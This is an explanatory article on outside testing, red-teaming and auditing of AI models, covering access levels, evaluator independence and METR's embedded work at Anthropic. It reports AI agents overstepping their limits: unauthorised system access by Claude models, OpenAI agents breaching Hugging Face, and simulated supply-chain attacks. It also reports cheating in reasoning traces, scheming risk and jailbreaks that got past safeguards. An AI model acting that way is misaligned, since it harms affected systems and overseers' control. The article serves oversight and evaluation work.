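# Outside review, red-teaming and public feedback as quality control for AI models

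## What outside checks on an AI model are and what they look for

An outside check on an AI model is a test or review by people who do not work for the model's developer, the company or group that built it. These outside evaluators can be government institutes, research groups, hired specialists or newspapers. They look for cases where the model gives wrong or harmful answers, helps people do damage, leaks information or otherwise behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Experts review the model's answers or the developer's evidence, testers attack the model to make it fail, and users and the public report what goes wrong.

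In January 2026 the British newspaper The Guardian published the results of an outside check on Google's AI Overviews, the short AI-written answers that appear above ordinary search results. The paper ran health searches and sent the answers to charities, medical experts and patient information groups, several of which found misleading or incorrect guidance, according to Search Engine Journal. When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, AI Overviews gave numbers but ignored age, sex, ethnicity and nationality, so a person with an abnormal result could have thought it was healthy. Google disputed the findings and said that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots. Even so, AI Overviews soon disappeared from two of the liver searches, as ARY News reported in *Google removes AI Overviews for liver tests following report on misleading data* (2026). The technology site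 Android Authority noted that Google had removed the summaries only for specific flagged phrases, so the removal did not cover other wordings of the same question. In November the charity Liver UK (2026) joined Cancer Research UK, Macmillan and others in an open letter asking the British government for safety standards on AI-generated health information.

### Flaws, incidents, safeguards and jailbreaks

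A flaw is a behaviour or property of a model, or of its safeguards, that breaks its intended behaviour or could cause harm. An incident is an event in which a flaw caused harm or nearly did. Other definitions differ slightly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. It counts an event as an incident only if harm, loss or a policy violation has resulted. It uses two terms for conditions that may lead to an incident: "hazard", which comes from safety engineering, and "vulnerability", which security professionals use.

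The liver answer was a flaw on either definition, although every number in it may have been right for somebody. Whether it was also an incident is less clear. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its entry on the case, *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), classes it as an incident because the harm is "realized and ongoing". But the entry's AI-generated explanation relies on experts' warnings about what such answers could do to patients and identifies nobody whom they harmed, so "hazard" would have been the safer label. Better evidence is hard to get because, as Menczer explains in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026), when AI guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers cannot measure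 the consequences.

A refusal can be right or wrong depending on who asked. If a model declines to state the lethal dose of a common painkiller, it may protect a person in crisis or fail a nurse checking a prescription, and often it cannot tell which of them is asking. A tester who looks only for dangerous answers will score the refusal as a success even in the nurse's case, where it is a flaw.

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, shows up over many conversations. A single agreeable reply proves little, since the user may be right. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that the phrasing of a user's input affects how sycophantic a model is. A tester who asks neutral questions may therefore miss flattery that users with firm opinions see every day.

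When a secret leaks, the harm is obvious, but the flaw may not be in the model at all. In October 2026 researchers at Parameter Labs found that opening a public link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose the reader's own private chats. A flaw in a software library for typing mathematics let an attacker run code inside the victim's logged-in session. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), the researchers reported the problem on 18 October, and OpenAI confirmed it and rated it critical on 21 October and had fixed it by 26 October. The researchers received $5,000. They had tested only on their own accounts, and there is no known incident involving the flaw.

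A safeguard is a protection against misuse or error, such as trained refusals, filters or monitoring. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In its December 2025 trends report, AISI wrote that it had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested. A *Science & Tech Spotlight* published that month by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, similarly describes all current generative AI systems as open to misuse, even with safeguards. The effort a jailbreak took is therefore more informative than the fact that it succeeded. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak one model as another released only six months apart from it.

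### Who does the checking, and what they check

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort evaluations by how independent the evaluators are from the company that provides the system. First-party evaluations are in-house, second-party evaluators work under contract to the company, and third-party evaluators have no contract with it. Longpre and Appel add that there are grey areas throughout.

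Companies use "third party" more loosely. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) applies the term to assessors who sign non-disclosure agreements, are offered payment by the company, and must let it review and approve their work before publication. OpenAI states that no payment depends on the result, and some assessors turn the money down. These assessors are still second-party evaluators by Longpre and Appel's test. Government institutes such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), fall between second and third party. They answer to their governments, but developers choose whether to let them test unreleased models.

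GAO's own test was a full third-party check. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as would-be attackers on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that two platforms produced information for a bombing and two for attacks on the electricity grid, each in less than 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards in every case, including refusals and account suspensions, but the investigators got round them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

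According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, OpenAI said that the test used an older version of ChatGPT, and Google said that it used earlier models. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content. GAO tried only one scenario on each platform, did not test every step of the plans and found that some details were wrong. GAO's director of IT and cybersecurity said that the sample was not statistically significant. The test shows that the safeguards of four widely used products failed at least once, but it does not provide a failure rate or, because GAO withheld which chatbot produced which plan, a ranking of the products.

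GAO tested finished products with all their safeguards in place. Other checks test something different, and results from testing one thing do not apply to another.

- **The bare model.** Evaluators who want to know what a model is capable of need a version without the protections. OpenAI has given testers in biology and cybersecurity models both with and without safety mitigations. Some received a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. How much access evaluators need is a large subject of its own.
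- **The company's practices.** Anthropic credits CAISI and AISI with help on its evidence requirements, its monitoring of deployed models and its capacity to respond quickly. After it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, it also planned an independent review with METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.
- **The written safety claims.** Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, it retrained the model itself to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. OpenAI asked them to review its methods and results instead, changed the procedure in response, and published its reasons for the recommendations it did not adopt.

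### Why insiders miss flaws

Developers have computing power, internal data and knowledge of their own models that few outsiders can match, but they still miss flaws, partly because the people who decide how a model should behave tend to imagine the same situations when they write its tests. OpenAI lists protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation" as a purpose of external assessment. Government testers found a flaw that Anthropic had missed in its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect jailbreaks. They built a universal jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests, and it evaded the standard detection methods. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness rather than only patching that exploit.

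Developers also have limited expertise. No developer employs a specialist in every field in which people will use its model, and Longpre and colleagues point out that people use models in settings nobody considered during development. State evaluators can also draw on national security information about real attackers that companies cannot access.

An employee who finds a serious flaw in the week before a launch also faces pressure not to delay the employer's product. Outside evaluators do not have that conflict of interest. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, adds that this independence matters for choosing which risks to test as well as for the verdict. Outside evaluators still face time pressure, and AISI named tight timelines before release as a key challenge of its own work.

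The launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how much a developer's own tests and an outside check can differ. OpenAI's safety overview reported that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its developer's intentions. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other programs depend on. The two findings can both be true, because OpenAI's covers restrictions in general, while AISI tested one kind of conduct with a newly built evaluation. But nobody could have inferred AISI's finding from OpenAI's overall comparison.

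### Why fixed tests are not enough

Most in-house testing, and a good deal of outside testing, relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a set way of scoring. They are easy to repeat and let testers compare models, but they cover only a tiny fraction of what people could type into a chatbot. With a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, there are 10,000²⁰, or 10⁸⁰, possible sequences of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁶⁰ made sense, 10²⁰ would remain, and a benchmark of 10,000 questions would sample one in 10¹⁶ of them.

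Benchmarks are informative because a model that handles one wording of a question usually handles similar ones, but jailbreaks exploit the exceptions. AISI warned in 2024 that automated tests do not mirror real use and should not support strong claims in isolation. It used them to decide where slower human testing was worthwhile. OpenAI took a similar position on its own results. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing, the company added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

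### What each kind of outside check is good at finding

Expert review is the best way to find flaws in answers that look good. Only someone who knows liver medicine will notice that a tidy table of normal values leaves out the patient's age and sex. Experts can also judge how much a dangerous answer would help the person who receives it. OpenAI had a panel of biology specialists test their own scenarios on helpful-only versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and score how much the model would help an expert compared with a novice. These scores are still estimates. Measuring the help directly requires a study in which people attempt a task with and without the AI, and AISI notes that such studies are too slow to cover every subject.

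In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. This finds failures that ordinary use would rarely produce, including those that require a combination of weaknesses. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. Under certain conditions, an attacker could control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined conventional software flaws with a hijacking of the AI agent and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Testing in this depth limits coverage. AISI wrote in 2024 that its expert red-teamers usually tested each scenario only once.

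Red-teaming takes its name from Cold War military exercises in which a red team played the Soviet side. Computer security specialists later adopted the idea, and GAO describes their red teams as imitating an adversary's attack to find weak points in an organisation's infrastructure. In generative AI, the term has come closer to penetration testing, which probes the security of a particular system. OpenAI dates its work with external testers to the launch of GPT-4 in 2023, and AISI began building its evaluation team that November. Organisations still use the term differently. OpenAI reserves "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards and lists expert probing separately, whereas AISI has used the term for both.

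Public reporting has the widest reach, because users bring languages, jobs and problems that testers did not foresee. Anthropic found that public bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, produce many varied reports, while specialist teams are better at subtle attacks that require deep technical knowledge. One report can matter to several companies because similar systems often share flaws. However, many bounties cover only security, and Longpre and Appel want developers to extend them to other safety problems. Users are also unlikely to report errors they cannot recognise, such as a misleading normal range that reassures a patient.

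## How much access outside evaluators need

Users and bounty hunters test the public product, but evaluators who want to find flaws before release, or in parts of a system that the public never sees, can work only with what the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides this into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Computing power matters too. More of any of these can help evaluators find flaws, but providing it also burdens the developer, for example by taking up staff time or increasing the risk that a trade secret leaks.

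### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, evaluators send inputs to the model and read the outputs. They can find many dangerous abilities and jailbreaks this way, and the developer exposes little of its technology. But the results depend heavily on which prompts the evaluators think of. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model behave differently.

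Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, which may include the probability the model gave to each word it could have written. Evaluators can then estimate how likely a dangerous answer is without waiting for it to turn up by chance. They may also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) to bring out abilities it seemed to lack. Sharing the probabilities is risky for the developer because they can reveal parts of the model's design, such as the size of its internal layers.

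White-box access lets evaluators inspect the whole model, including its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. Evaluators can search these for things that the model detects but does not write down. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, gives an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Mythos Preview. In 0.8% of cases the model wrote that it might be in a test, but in 6.5% its activations showed unspoken signs of this. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access equivalent to that of the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the evaluators do not need it.

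White-box access also carries the greatest risk, because in the worst case an evaluator could reconstruct some of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that make it work. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the parameters on their own servers and having evaluators work on site or through a controlled interface. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model. Most of the evidence that these methods are useful comes from open models and developers' own research.

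### Safeguards and reasoning traces

Evaluators who have both the model without safeguards and the finished product can use the first to measure the model's abilities and the second to test its safeguards. Google offered both in 2024. Its technical report, as quoted in a discussion of the post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, describes outside groups that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks" and could turn its safety filters down or off. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version. Sharing a model without safeguards is risky for the developer because the model would also help a thief or a dishonest evaluator, for instance with a cyberattack.

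Reasoning traces are the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. An evaluator who reads them can find that a correct answer came from cheating, or that a wrong one was deliberate. When METR tested GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's traces. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it found many cases of cheating. An evaluator who saw only the final answers might have counted some of those cases as successes. Developers guard raw traces because a competitor who collected enough of them could train a model to imitate them.

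### Days and computing power

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet their duties under EU law, treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. They are therefore more likely to miss a flaw, and they can also overstate a danger that a second run would have ruled out.

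Longer tests take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a launch. Their results can also go out of date, since a developer may change the model so much in 20 business days that the evaluators have tested a different model from the one it releases. Even so, the usual complaint is that testing windows are too short. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that METR, Apollo Research and CAISI all lack the time and model access for rigorous testing.

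Incident investigators face similar limits. In July 2026 METR outlined the questions that an outside investigation of a misbehaving AI agent should answer and the access it might require. The next month METR published its findings on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes METR's investigation as the only outside one of the breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

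Computing power limits how many attacks evaluators can try. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. That is equivalent to running 1,000 A100 chips for 29 days. Few outside teams could pay for this, and request limits could stop even those with the money. Outside teams will probably learn more by trying attacks that the developer's search did not cover than by repeating it on a smaller scale.

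### When data can replace access

Goyal and colleagues tested how far one resource can make up for another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied each probe's access to the model, query limit and size. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

One task was to measure unfairness, defined as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes and had the probes estimate them. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was large enough to use them, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it.

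In another task, the probes had to detect a dishonest developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The researchers scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random dishonest case as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probes that saw only the final prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, its last hidden layer 0.06 and its first hidden layer 0.05. Even with full access, the average across all query and probe sizes was only about 0.7.

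The remaining task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' scores by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts and that one layer, probes scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, they scored 0.98.

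However, the probes were trained on models that had been told to lie. When Goyal and colleagues tried them on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. An evaluator looking for unknown forms of deception faces this harder task of detecting lies unlike those in training. More access sometimes made the results on it worse, possibly because the probes overfitted to the lies in their training data.

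In the study, "compute" means the size of the probe, which has at most 200,000 parameters, so the finding that compute often matters little does not apply to huge automated jailbreak searches. The models in the fairness and manipulation tasks were also tiny. Still, the results are a reason to decide what a check is for before negotiating over access. An evaluator can give up internal access in exchange for more queries when measuring unfairness, but not when looking for manipulation. Charnock and colleagues make the same point about backdoors, which are still very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

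### Internal documents

Evaluators can use documents to decide what to test and to check the developer's claims. Details of the training data show which dangerous subjects a model may have learned. The system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can show whether the model failed to answer because it couldn't or because it was instructed not to. Full internal test reports can expose selective reporting, such as citing results obtained only with safeguards switched on. Information about filters shows which gaps to probe.

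The material evaluators need is also useful to rivals, who could copy how the developer selects data, and to attackers, who could use the exact threshold that triggers a filter. Test transcripts may contain dangerous biological information. A developer that wants to reveal as little as possible can answer yes or no to specific questions. OpenAI, for example, once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This takes the company almost no effort, but the evaluator has to take its word.

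Anthropic gave much more access when METR reviewed its pilot report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. METR (2025) received the unredacted report, written answers to its questions, and a draft of the internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and it interviewed key employees. The draft review may have been the most useful of these, because a company's internal critics know which of its arguments are weakest.

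### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU code asks for "appropriate" access without saying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

- **AL1** gives evaluators black-box access, including earlier checkpoints, versions without safeguards and reasoning traces, with basic information and at least 20 business days. It suits minor updates and low-risk models.
- **AL2** adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, the responses of safety filters and a detailed account of how the developer ran its own tests. It suits models that are much more capable than earlier ones.
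- **AL3** adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days.

They regard AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as clearly within developers' reach, though the code's text leaves room for disagreement on both points. On their reading, a one-week test falls short of even the lowest level, however good the model access.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) on how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. At the higher levels, the audit covers the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

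| Level | Length | Typical access | What auditors can still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, reasoning traces, some documents | Deliberate concealment, abilities that are hard to bring out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of past incidents, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
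| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Collusion between several parties, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most for deciding how far to trust a result, because auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

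### Harm before the final version

Most outside tests examine a final or nearly final checkpoint shortly before release. By then the developer's own staff may have used the model for weeks or months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. A test before release comes too late if the model misbehaves or someone steals it during that time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this argument in January 2025 and called for better monitoring of internal use, more openness about unreleased models and stronger protection for whistleblowers.

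AISI suggests testing at intervals throughout a model's life. Evaluators could test when a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer connects a released model to new tools, or when outside researchers find a way to get more capability out of existing models.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) goes further and proposes that outsiders examine the training itself. Its main concern is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals of its own while hiding them from its developers. Testers can miss a scheming model if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and they cannot follow its reasoning. But an earlier checkpoint may have been clumsier, or may have reasoned more openly, before training removed the visible signs. Apollo Research describes three kinds of assessment, from which an evaluator could learn different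 things:

- **Checkpoint tests.** Evaluators test saved versions from different stages of training and look for behaviour that appears and then vanishes. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, but evaluators learn more if they can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on what they find.
- **Data inspections.** Evaluators examine the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model. They can then see whether training repeatedly rewarded scheming, which tests on checkpoints cannot show.
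- **Process reviews.** The developer records what it noticed during training and how it responded. If it keeps adding training examples whenever it sees alarming reasoning, it may end up with a model that only sounds better.

Apollo Research thinks it likely that scheming is much easier to detect during training, but is "very uncertain" about this. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge in ordinary use, so evaluators have no real case to test their methods on. Apollo Research also has a stake in the idea, because it hopes to carry out assessments during training itself. But the proposal would not delay releases, because evaluators could work while training continues. A developer could also start with an old training run, or with the data from between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

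Evaluators embedded in a company can also examine more than the final model. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, finished a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses in systems that an outsider with only a model interface could not have tested. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators, who can have deep access, and a larger number of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less.

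The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says outside assessments complement internal safety work but cannot replace it. It considers them especially valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability, when a developer adopts a new kind of safeguard, or when testing requires specialised or classified knowledge. Developers have an interest in remaining mainly responsible for checking their own models. But Apollo Research, which wants much more outside scrutiny, also accepts that developers know their own training runs better than any outsider could.

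### Assessing a company instead of a model

A company can run several unreleased models at once, and the danger depends on how it uses and monitors them as well as on what each can do. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) therefore set out a plan to assess each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026 and published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

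METR examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and reports of past misbehaviour. It then wrote a private report for each company, asked each which non-public facts METR could disclose, and wrote the public report.

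METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says this conclusion needed fewer caveats than those of earlier projects because of the breadth of the analysis and the depth of access. It also argues that, for this kind of risk, periodic assessments of companies are much more promising than tests of a single model at release. METR's access to models was close to AAL-1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, but METR examined far more of each company than that level requires.

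The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a company with worse results would have stayed. Companies could also redact or anonymise their own information, and METR disclosed this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor corrections and additions in response. METR says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

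METR has continued this approach. Its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise from August to October 2026, and METR now names Amazon as a participant in its pilot assessments.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

Deeper access requires developers to trust the evaluator's security as well as its intentions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and only the researchers evaluating a model can see its outputs. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

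Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train on them, even by accident, and a high score on the next model will mean little. An evaluator who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers may reveal them to the developer. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argue that useful outside evaluation depends on it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for safeguards that protect both evaluators and the developer's data during remote testing.

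One technical answer is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs a program without letting the machine's owner see inside. The developer puts in the model, the evaluator puts in the test, and only the agreed results come out. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove mathematically that a result came from a particular model without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large models. Enclaves also currently require all parties to be online at the same time.

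Simpler measures can protect information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data and reasoning traces. Evaluators can work on the developer's machines, with a limit on how much they can copy out. Or they can send the developer instructions for an AI grader that searches the data for warning signs and returns only scores, although Apollo Research expects evaluators would need to see some raw data to get the instructions right. These measures do not work for a secret that fits in a sentence or two, such as a new training method. Once an evaluator has learned it, no technical control can stop them from sharing it, so developers rely on non-disclosure agreements.

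## Who pays outside evaluators and who decides what they publish

Non-disclosure agreements protect a developer's secrets, but they can also let the developer influence what the public learns about its models. Evaluators with deep access see a lot they cannot publish, so readers have to take more of their conclusions on trust. That trust depends partly on how independent the evaluators are of the developer.

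### Questions to ask about independence

An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. A reader can ask who chose the evaluator, who paid for the work, who could end the evaluator's access to the model, who could block or change the report, whether the evaluator owns part of the company, and what personal ties connect the evaluator and the company.

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. Even a company that never interferes with the work can pick a reviewer it expects to be lenient, and the public does not hear about the candidates it passed over.

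An evaluator who hopes for another contract has a reason to please the client. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators in the company. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says pooled or government funding would be better. Some evaluators take no money but accept free tokens, the units of text developers use to measure and charge for model use. Tokens that only cover the cost of the test are closer to access than to pay, but they become a benefit when the evaluator also uses them for its own research.

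When a developer controls access to its model, evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their reports, even if the developer never asks them to or threatens to withdraw access.

A developer can control what an evaluator publishes through a veto, which lets it block the whole report, a right to edit, which lets it change how findings are worded, or a right to redact, which lets it remove passages. Redaction does less damage if evaluators may say that passages were removed and whether the missing material mattered to their conclusions.

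Evaluators who own shares in a developer could lose money if they publish a critical report, and this conflict is the simplest to rule out. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the developer they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Personal ties are harder to rule out because AI safety is a small field in which people move between developers, evaluators and funders. Someone with no ties to any of these groups may know too little about the models to evaluate them well.

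One serious limit on an evaluator's independence can outweigh several safeguards. For example, an evaluator who takes no money from the developer and owns no shares in it is of little use to the public if the developer can block the report.

### The agreement between Anthropic and METR

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started this with a team from METR. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says the team has six people. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that they have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic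 encourages its staff to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted material.

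METR had already used a similar freedom in its March 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic report, where it went through five redactions (METR, 2026). It suggested a more accurate label for one of them and judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgement, but they knew how much had been removed and why.

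Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. The evaluators also work on site, but their authority is different because a bank cannot refuse examiners. Anthropic itself also chose METR. Anthropic is working with Accenture and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

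### The first result and what Anthropic removed from it

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The pace matters for safety because a company whose models help to build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems in each one. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

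METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

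When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But according to a note at the top of the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because competitors could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their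 contents.

For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the terms it had announced three weeks earlier mentioned only narrow categories. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Readers of later METR reports on Anthropic may want to check which terms applied.

In its pilot assessment of four companies earlier in the year, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. METR publishes such a statement with each of these reports, so readers can see that the November assessment relies much more on hidden evidence.

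### What a reader can still conclude

The published benchmark analysis only loosely supports the claim that progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR's lowest alternative estimate, 1.1, would mean a small change. The case for a figure near 2 therefore depends partly on METR's reading of documents that the public cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them.

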